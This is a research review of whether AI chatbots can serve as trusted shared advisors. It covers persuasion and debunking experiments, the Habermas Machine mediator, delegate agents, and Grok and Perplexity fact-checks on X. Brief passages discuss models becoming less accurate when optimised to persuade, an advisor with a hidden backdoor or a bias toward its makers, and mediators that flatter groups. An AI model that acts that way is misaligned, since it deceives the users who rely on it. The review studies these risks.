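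An earlier experiment had found no overall benefit from AI fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that someone believes minus the percentage of false ones. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, while the AI fact-checks lowered it by 4.5, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

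He and colleagues point to three differences that might explain the conflicting results. ChatGPT 3.5 could not search the web, the headlines in the earlier study were not all recent, and participants saw fixed text instead of talking to a live chatbot. The lack of web search probably mattered a great deal, because ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 of the true ones false and was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks had helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, the ones the AI was worst at identifying.

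Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when the AI called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure. The rise suggests that people may read "I don't know" as mild support, though participants in the later experiments mostly treated it as a reason for doubt. An AI advisor that admits uncertainty would need to explain what people should conclude from it.

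### More claims, less accuracy

The debunking experiments suggested that evidence accounts for most of the persuasion. Research on political chatbots supports this, but also shows that evidence can persuade people even when it is false.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position using one of several strategies. A model that concentrated on facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive, while a model that appealed to people's moral values was less persuasive than one given only that basic instruction. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added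 less than one point on a 100-point scale, and using ten times as much computing power to train the model added about 1.6 points.

The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions.

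Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they started out opposed. In those conditions the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

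The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts when they try to make as many claims as possible. If so, a developer who rewarded an advisor for changing minds could make it less truthful without meaning to. But the trade-off is not inevitable. Training models to imitate conversations that had worked well before made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

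People are poor at detecting false claims in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants also rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". Their ratings were almost unrelated to the proportion of claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

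Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI advisor would probably need repeated conversations to keep opinions changed, which makes errors in a single conversation less serious and consistent errors more serious.

In an experiment that *Nature* published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that similar experiments in Canada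 and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points, and that chatbots persuaded people much less when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. This difference in accuracy would be a serious flaw in an advisor that both sides had to trust.

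The results on polarization depend on who talks to which chatbot. People moved towards the other side when they talked to its chatbot, but Nature Asia reports that those who talked to their own side's chatbot became slightly firmer supporters. The second experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people would more often talk to their own side's chatbot, since most liberals and most conservatives in that experiment chose to.

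### Good records and wrong answers

Users might still protect themselves by learning from experience which AI to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, probability and logic that had definite answers. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the AI always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

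On the fifth question, 95 percent of students switched to the AI's answer when its first four answers had all been right, 80 percent when half had been right, and 61 percent when all had been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, because the student had been very unsure about that question. So the students did learn from the AI's record, but most still accepted its advice after four wrong answers in a row.

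A good record also made the AI's errors more persuasive. When a previously reliable AI argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, 23 of 24 students accepted it. The group was small, and the students had little confidence in their original answers. But the result shows the danger of an advisor that has a hidden backdoor, or that is honest except on subjects in which its makers have a stake. People would be more likely to believe its false answers after years of correct ones.

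Without feedback, the students could no longer tell good advisors from bad ones. An AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and one that had always been right 38 percent, which was not a reliable difference. Students who did get feedback noticed that a bad advisor was often wrong, but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

Jones and colleagues point out that many historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. People who consult an advisor about them are like the students without feedback.

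### Accuracy and instructions

These findings weaken one argument for a shared advisor, that people need not trust it much if it persuades them with evidence. People still take most of its facts on trust, so an advisor that persuades them has to be accurate for much the same reason as one they defer to.

The benefit can be put as a simple sum. Suppose that a fraction *s* of an AI's conversations about false theories argue against them and lower belief by *d* points, and that the rest argue for them and raise belief by *b* points. Then

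*average movement towards the truth = s × d − (1 − s) × b*

For standard GPT-4o in Costello and colleagues' experiments, *d* was 12.9 and *b* was 11.9. If the model argued for the truth 90 percent of the time, it would move people about 10 points towards the truth on average. If it did so half the time, the average shift would be close to zero. With the instruction to be accurate, *d* was 11.0 and *b* was 4.6, so arguing for the truth half the time would still move people about 3 points towards it.

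Greater trust in AI would not improve this balance by itself. Across the four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more by it, whichever side it took. Political views made no reliable difference. Convincing the public to trust an advisor would therefore probably increase both *d* and *b*, and would help only if the advisor was usually right.

Whoever writes the advisor's instructions can change this balance, since researchers got the same model to debunk or promote a theory by changing what they told it to do. An instruction to be accurate protects users only while it remains in place, and xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt show that owners do alter such instructions. Vargiu and Nai ask who will control this power to persuade, and call for rules on how companies train and optimise their models as well as on the models' output. Hackenburg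 and colleagues (2026) argue that giving rival campaigns equal access to the best AI would not solve the problem, because its makers could still decide which positions it can be used to argue for.

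## Experiments with AI mediators in divided groups

An AI mediator only drafts statements that both camps can accept, whereas the AI in most of the experiments so far argued for a particular answer. Opponents might therefore reach agreement through a mediator without trusting its judgement on the question that divides them.

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, who discussed British policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

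### How the machine drafts a statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. A full round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. An LLM reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second, smaller LLM predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
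4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques. The members rank those too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

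DeepMind had trained the first model on statements that earlier groups rated highly, and the second on how people in those groups ranked statements.

Suppose five residents disagree about whether their town should close its high street to cars. Two firmly want it closed, one mildly wants it closed, and two fear that the shops would lose customers. To keep the example short, the machine drafts only three statements:

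- **Close:** "The street should close to cars, because traffic makes it dirty and dangerous."
- **Keep open:** "The street should stay open, because its shops depend on customers who drive."
- **Trial:** "We want a safe street and shops that survive. The town should close the street on Saturdays for six months and publish the shops' takings before it decides anything permanent."

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
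|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm supporters of closure | Close | Trial | Keep open |
| One mild supporter | Trial | Close | Keep open |
| Two opponents | Keep open | Trial | Close |

The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. Trial beats Close by three votes to two, because the mild supporter and both opponents prefer it, and it beats Keep open by the same margin. It wins even though only one resident ranks it first. Supporters and opponents can both sign it without giving up their views on whether the shops would survive. In the critique round, an opponent might object that takings can fall for other reasons, and the revised statement could add a comparison with a nearby street.

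This rule does not protect a minority by itself. If the mild supporter had preferred Close to Trial, Close would have beaten both alternatives. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system tried several rules, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member.

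The machine also relies on people ranking the statements sincerely. If the two firm supporters falsely ranked Trial last, no statement would beat both of the others, and the Schulze method would produce a tie between Close and Keep open. The mediator that Hörner and colleagues designed for states on the brink of war made such lies disadvantageous, but the Habermas Machine does nothing to discourage them. The 2026 assessment lists this as an unsolved problem.

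### What changed in the groups

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

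The AI modestly outperformed amateurs, who wrote a single statement and received no critiques. A skilled mediator does much more than write, so the result does not show that the AI could replace one. Its practical advantage is that it took seconds to do what took people several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred whichever statement they saw last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Members ranked the revisions based on their critiques higher.

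Members also moved closer together on the issues themselves. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the effect of one person switching to the larger side in one group out of five. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

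In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. So the drafting and voting seem to have increased agreement in a way that reading opponents' views did not. An AI may not have been necessary, because opinions converged in much the same way in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The evidence is stronger for this form of mediation, in which a go-between hears each side in private, than for any particular advantage of using an AI.

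Minority opinions had more weight in the final statement than the minority's share of the group would suggest. The researchers estimated each camp's weight by placing each text on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent in the revision. Yet people moved more often towards the majority, which grew in about 30 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

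The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. When separate groups shift in the same direction, the mediator may be steering them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between which way the machine's statements leaned and which way the groups moved, though nine questions are too few to rule out a slight influence.

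### Agreement about what?

Some critics think that people who use AI to produce agreement misunderstand what discussion is for. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the nature of the agreement such systems generate. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. On this view, people who finished a discussion as divided as before but with a better understanding of their opponents' reasons would have deliberated well, even though a measure of agreement would show no progress.

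Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the machine reduces participation to writing and rating opinions alone. He also notes that an LLM generated the questions and the designers then removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. This was a reasonable precaution in an experiment, but it means the machine succeeded on disputes that people could discuss fairly calmly.

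The designers answer that common ground is different from consensus. In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give them an agenda for their next discussion. They also say that the machine's statements should always be proposals that people can reject. This partly answers Volpe, but the machine they tested was trained to produce statements that people endorse. A system trained that way will record a disagreement only if the members like a statement that does so.

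People may also agree only because the wording is vague. In the high street example, the machine could have written, "We want a street that is safe and prosperous." All five residents might have ranked it first without bringing the town any closer to a decision. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that LLMs used this way create "illusions of consensus" out of generic statements that almost anyone could accept.

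Connor's main subject is Polis, an older platform on which people vote on one another's short comments and software identifies the comments that are popular in each group of like-minded voters. A Dutch civic association stopped using it after one trial. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that he could see no substantive connection between the comments Polis had labelled as consensus. The Habermas Machine avoids that particular fault because it reads the opinions and writes a connected text.

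Vagueness probably does not explain the results in small groups. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, outside judges found them more informative than the human-written ones, and members' positions on the underlying question shifted. Vagueness is a greater risk in larger groups, because a statement that has to satisfy more people will contain fewer specific proposals. The designers warn that large groups might get short, bland statements.

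One proposal is to seek agreement in stages. A thousand residents could form a hundred groups of ten, and each group would agree on a statement. An AI mediator would then look for common ground among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten clusters this produced. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage and see where a demand had been dropped. The proposal still needs testing at that scale.

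### Agents that deliberate for absent people

Even with a fast mediator, people have to find time to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a statement for the group, and ranks the statements other agents propose. A weekly email shows the user something the agent has done, and the user can correct it. By the time the paper was written, the site had hosted 140 discussions and 159 agents.

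The agents' opinions were probably more alike than their users' opinions were. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.75 within a discussion, where 1 means identical. Opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.65, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran on outside systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar.

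Low and colleagues think the models' own views on a topic may be replacing what the agents know about their users. If so, an agreement among agents could be largely an agreement between similar models. Users can correct an agent only if they notice its mistake, and the service is meant to save them from having to watch it that closely.

The site also provides some evidence on vagueness. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using LLMs to judge how well each statement represented the agents and how useful it would be to someone drafting a policy. No method was best on both measures.

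### Opinions and hostility

The Habermas Machine's main results concern only people's positions on issues, but people can agree on a policy and still despise one another. The experiments on election denial suggested that hostility does not necessarily fall when opinions change.

Private mediation may be poorly suited to reducing dislike. Members can be frank because nobody else sees what they write, but they have no chance to discover that an opponent is decent or willing to listen. The 2026 assessment acknowledges that the process lacks the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet, but does not settle whether an agreement can last without them.

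Other systems help opponents talk to each other directly. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, an LLM suggested ways to rephrase messages in conversations about gun control. Tessler and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI can temper partisan discussion. Their Habermas Machine, by contrast, replaces direct contact.

An AI can also moderate a live discussion. The 2026 assessment describes a study by Gelauff and colleagues (2023) of an automated moderator on Stanford University's platform for deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their opinions. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including how much they had learned about people very different from themselves. This result is encouraging, though learning about opponents is only a first step towards disliking them less.

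Experiments with AI mediators have so far shown little about the hardest case, in which people would rather not deal with their opponents at all. Even the Israelis and Palestinians who agreed on joint demands during the war in Gaza were already peacebuilders.

### Who agrees to take part

A real assembly has to attract volunteers, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether AI would deter them. They described tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or keeping order, to 1,850 German adults, and randomly varied whether they said a human or an AI would do each one.

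People were less interested in taking part when an AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion. The average effect was small, with interest falling by 0.30 points from an average of about 4, while individual answers typically varied by about 2 points either way. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance, and those who saw large risks showed more. An assembly run by AI would therefore tend to lose the people who worry most about AI, which would be especially damaging if it were discussing limits on AI.

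The reluctance also depended on the task. The German participants objected to AI summarising and organising people's arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but they rated AI fact-checkers much like human ones. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that some people who would not want an AI to speak for their group might still accept one as a source of facts.

These findings are compatible with the machine's popularity among its users. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people to imagine a discussion, and taking part in one might change their minds. In surveys after the British experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people have to decide whether to attend before they have that experience.

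The Habermas Machine's designers propose explaining to participants how the system works and letting them correct its predictions of their preferences. A human mediator could also edit the machine's drafts before the group saw them. That might reassure people who want a person in charge, though it would be somewhat slower.

### From mediator to authority

A mediator needs less trust than an authority because its users can judge much of its work themselves. The five residents know whether they can live with a Saturday closure, but if an AI told them the closure would not ruin the shops, they would have to take its word or examine its evidence.

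The two roles also differ in that a mediator succeeds if the members accept its statement, while an advisor's answer has to be true. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five residents wrongly believed that a neighbouring town's shops had closed after it banned cars, the statement most likely to please them would repeat the mistake. Training an advisor to win a group's endorsement would encourage it to flatter the group, much as chatbots flatter individual users.

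Success at mediation is therefore not evidence that an AI would be an accurate advisor. It does give some reason to hope that opponents will use the same system, since participants endorsed the statements knowing that an algorithm had written them. A mediator could also prepare the way for an advisor. Once the residents have accepted the trial, their quarrel about cars becomes a question about takings, which evidence can help to answer. Citizens' assemblies already combine the two roles by hearing experts before they deliberate, a stage missing from the machine's online assembly. The 2026 assessment suggests that an AI could supply this expertise, but warns that the AI might lead people to a predetermined conclusion.

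*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that placed a factually informed AI among people with differing opinions. Around the time of the 2024 US election, 1,265 people rated political statements as true or false on a five-point scale. Each then saw either three other participants' answers, or two participants' answers and a message from a bot. The bot drew on news articles from left, right and centre, and adapted its message to the kinds of news and argument each person was likely to prefer.

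People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only other participants' answers. They could also choose whose answers to follow in later rounds, and 70 percent chose the bot at least once. The experiment didn't test a bot that sent everyone the same message, so personalizing the messages may have made no difference.

Proma and colleagues also report that people who had encountered the bot went on to follow better-informed humans, but this finding is less secure. To make the groups comparable, the researchers excluded the most accurate source each person followed. For people who followed the bot, that source was the bot, so all the humans they chose to follow still counted. For people in the other group, it was the best-informed human they followed, so their remaining choices would look worse even if the bot had changed nothing.

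The bot supplied information and, unlike the Habermas Machine, did not have to find wording that everyone could accept. The researchers told it in advance which statements were true, so it did not have to work that out itself.

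## AI fact-checking in public use and surveys of trust

On X (formerly Twitter), anyone can ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to check a post by replying "@grok is this true?" Grok usually answers within a few minutes in the same thread, where other readers can see the answer. The AI search company Perplexity runs a rival account that works the same way. People who use these accounts choose their own questions, and no researcher has told the AI which answer to defend, so they come closer to consulting a shared advisor than most participants in the experiments did.

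Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language fact-check request that users made to the two accounts between February and September 2025. Their figures have changed over several revisions. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the latest version, from September 2026, gives 1,555,275. Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

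### A bot for each party

In the February version, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users' choices in public therefore resemble those people made when He and colleagues offered them two slanted chatbots.

This sorting would do little harm if the two bots gave the same verdicts. They agree in one respect, as both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. In *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) report the same pattern among the volunteers who correct posts on X. So the bot that Republicans prefer often gives them unwelcome news about their own side, which is roughly what Shulman hoped a model built by conservatives would do. But if one party's supporters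 post more false claims, an accurate shared advisor will seem biased to anyone who expects both sides to be wrong equally often.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans read fact-checks written by AI. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

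He and colleagues had found that a chatbot's perceived slant made little difference to how much it changed people's views. Their chatbots were new to the participants, though, while Grok has a famous owner with well-known political views. People may accept a slanted answer more readily than an answer from a source they associate with their political opponents. If so, a company or government that people already distrust would struggle to launch a shared advisor, however accurate the advisor was.

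### How often the bots agree

Shulman's proposal relies on separate AI systems reaching the same answer, so that people can agree without using the same system. Comparing Grok and Perplexity gives a rough idea of how often commercial products do this.

| Verdicts compared | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X | Renault and colleagues, February 2026 version | 52.6% |
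| Grok's account and human fact-checkers | same version, 100 posts | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's account and human fact-checkers | same version, 100 posts | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | same version, 100 posts | 64.0% |
| The Grok-3 model and human fact-checkers | September 2026 version, 188 posts | 57.9% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | September 2026 version, 188 posts | 59.3% |

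On 13.6 percent of the posts that both bots rated, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Unless the bots were judging different claims in the same post, one of them must have been wrong. On the remaining third of posts, their verdicts differed without being opposites. A Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity about the same post therefore have about an even chance of getting the same verdict and about a one-in-seven chance of getting opposite ones.

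The bots look better when compared with human fact-checkers. In the February version, both accounts agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with one another. In the September version, which used three fact-checkers and more posts, Grok-3 agreed with the professionals 58 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another. Many of the posts must therefore have been hard to classify, and the 58 percent figure is not Grok-3's accuracy rate.

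The February version also found that versions of Grok did better when the researchers queried them through xAI's API than when the public asked the Grok account on X. Good test results for a company's best model therefore don't guarantee that its public product is as accurate.

Wack and Warren found more agreement in early 2026. They gave a Perplexity model posts that Grok had already judged. When Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Much of the difference comes from the method, though the bots may also have improved. This comparison left out posts on which Perplexity was undecided or Grok had given a mixed answer. Treating every agreement in the older study as a clear "true" or "false", and leaving out the in-between cases, gives a similar figure, about 79 percent. Two commercial bots seem to agree about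 four times in five when both give a clear verdict.

### Doubts about posts that are true

Wack and Warren studied what people ask Grok about, using 47,899 questions from January and February 2026. These were a 10 percent random sample of replies containing phrases such as "is this true", so people probably asked almost half a million such questions in those two months. They used another AI model to classify Grok's answers, and two people checked a sample of the classifications.

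Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in the main sample and judged 51.4 percent of them true. The proportion varied little by subject, from 49 percent for religion and identity to 58 percent for science and climate. These figures show what Grok told users, and its verdicts may have been wrong. But Perplexity judged a similar proportion true, 50.2 percent.

Wack and Warren found that only 8 percent of verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations told people that a claim was true. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and they mostly choose ones that look false. Grok answers whatever people send it, so it can reassure a reader who wrongly doubts an accurate report. This matters for agreement because disbelief in something true can divide two people just as easily as belief in something false.

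Most of Grok's answers don't let users check the evidence. Only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8 percent gave a verdict with no support. Someone who believes a typical answer from Grok is therefore mostly deferring to it, whereas the chatbots in the debunking experiments gave people detailed evidence to judge.

### Speed, audience and Community Notes

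Community Notes is X's older system for correcting posts. Volunteers write a short note about a post, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. Grok's answers appear without requiring any such agreement between opposing camps.

The requirement delays notes and limits how many are displayed. Volunteers wrote a note on 15.6 percent of the posts Wack and Warren examined, but only 3.3 percent had a note on display. Grok typically answered within a minute of being asked, while a displayed note typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post was accurate, but X displayed none of them because its rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Raters marked the notes calling posts accurate "helpful" 61 percent of the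 time, compared with 50 percent for the critical ones.

Bots and Community Notes sometimes seem to contradict each other. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that bots rated as true 21 to 28 percent of posts that Community Notes had labeled misleading. Some of these conflicts are probably milder than they look. Wack and Warren found that 37 percent of the notes displayed on posts Grok rated true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the central claim. A real photograph, for example, can mislead because it is five years old.

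Grok's answers also reach far fewer people than a displayed note does. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Most questions came in the middle of threads, where few casual readers would see them. Grok's answers should help create common knowledge because they are public, but in practice most are hardly more public than a private chat.

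Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8 percent of users asked Grok only once, and conclude that adoption was broad but shallow. That figure probably overstates how many people tried it and never returned. Their sample included only a small fraction of Grok's replies, so it would miss most questions from someone who asked regularly. The sample also began on the day X integrated Grok, when many people were only experimenting. More than half of the questions were in languages other than English, so the service was international from the start.

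X now combines the two approaches. It has accepted notes written by AI since September 2025, but human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that AI writers produced about 11 percent of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18 percent in the first weeks of January 2026. In a three-month trial on X, an AI system wrote about 1,600 notes, and raters with different political views scored them higher than notes people wrote on the same posts. Because the AI drafts text for people to judge, it works more like the Habermas Machine than an authority.

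Indicator also reports evidence that Grok reduced participation in Community Notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to predict participation without it. They then found fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than predicted. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline in new notes but do not claim that Grok caused it. Three months of data is a weak basis for such a prediction, and participation may have been falling for other reasons. Still, a volunteer might reasonably stop spending half an hour on a note when a bot has already answered the question.

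### Two wars with Iran

An advisor's quality matters most in a crisis, when false reports spread quickly and reliable evidence is scarce. The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 tested the bots under those conditions.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 posts by Grok from the first days of the June 2025 conflict. In one case, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it said it showed Tel Aviv and challenged readers to ask Grok. Users asked 353 times and received 312 answers, which contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok also described captions that were not in the video.

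Before X displayed a Community Note on the post, 34 percent of Grok's answers said that the video showed real damage at some airport. If the answers were independent, two people who asked separately had about a 45 percent chance of getting opposite answers about whether the damage was real. So using one system does not ensure that everyone gets the same answer. Because the answers were public, people could also pick the one they liked and show it to their opponents.

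Grok's answers improved after volunteers had written the Community Note. It began citing the note within a minute or so of its appearance and used it 67 times to explain that the video was fake, although some wrong answers continued. Grok was also consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, saying in all of its more than 170 answers that it could not confirm the claim.

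Grok also relied on human work during the second war, which began on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counted how often Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Citations rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day, and reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. After a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, some posts claimed that footage of the attack came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeated the finding to people who would probably never have visited a Persian website. ASL19 gives examples of accurate answers and mentions failures, but its count measures Factnameh's influence rather than the accuracy of Grok's answers.

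The British charity Full Fact recorded failures during the same war. From February 2026, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three of Google's Gemini models about circulating claims shortly before publishing their own fact-checks. They found 39 major errors in five months. Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. After Full Fact published its articles, some models gave correct answers and others repeated their mistakes.

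These 39 cases came from claims difficult or popular enough for professionals to investigate, and they are not an error rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the testers had given the models links to posts instead of the images themselves. Both objections have some merit, since most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Leading models with web access now do much better on written questions, and correctly answer most questions about very recent news.

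Earlier tests found larger problems. NewsGuard (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. It concludes that giving models curated evidence is the most promising way to improve them.

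The two wars support that conclusion. A bot can spread a finding across languages faster than the people who made it, but people have to make the finding first. If Zhou and Hou are right that Grok discourages volunteers, the bots may be weakening one of the sources they depend on for accuracy.

### Use, trust and deference

People can use a source without trusting it, so a million requests for fact-checks don't necessarily mean that the public already treats AI as an epistemic authority. People can also believe an AI's answers while saying that they don't trust it.

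Some people who tag Grok are not looking for information. Wack and Warren classified 24 percent of the questions in their sample as rhetorical or as containing no real question, and noted that some users tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post. Others may tag it to support their side of an argument, already confident of what it will say. Even a sincere question is weak evidence of trust, since it takes only a few seconds to type.

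Surveys can ask people directly whether they trust AI, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. Someone who says they trust ChatGPT more than a politician may be expressing a low opinion of politicians, and someone who trusts it with a recipe may not trust it on immigration. Glauser notes that little is known about how the public sees AI fact-checking in particular.

In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok says that the claims people send it are true. The median answer was between 45 and 54 percent, in line with the rate they had found on X. People therefore seem to expect Grok to confirm claims as well as reject them. That helps an advisor whose confirmations are meant to be taken seriously, but respondents could have guessed the proportion correctly while doubting every verdict.

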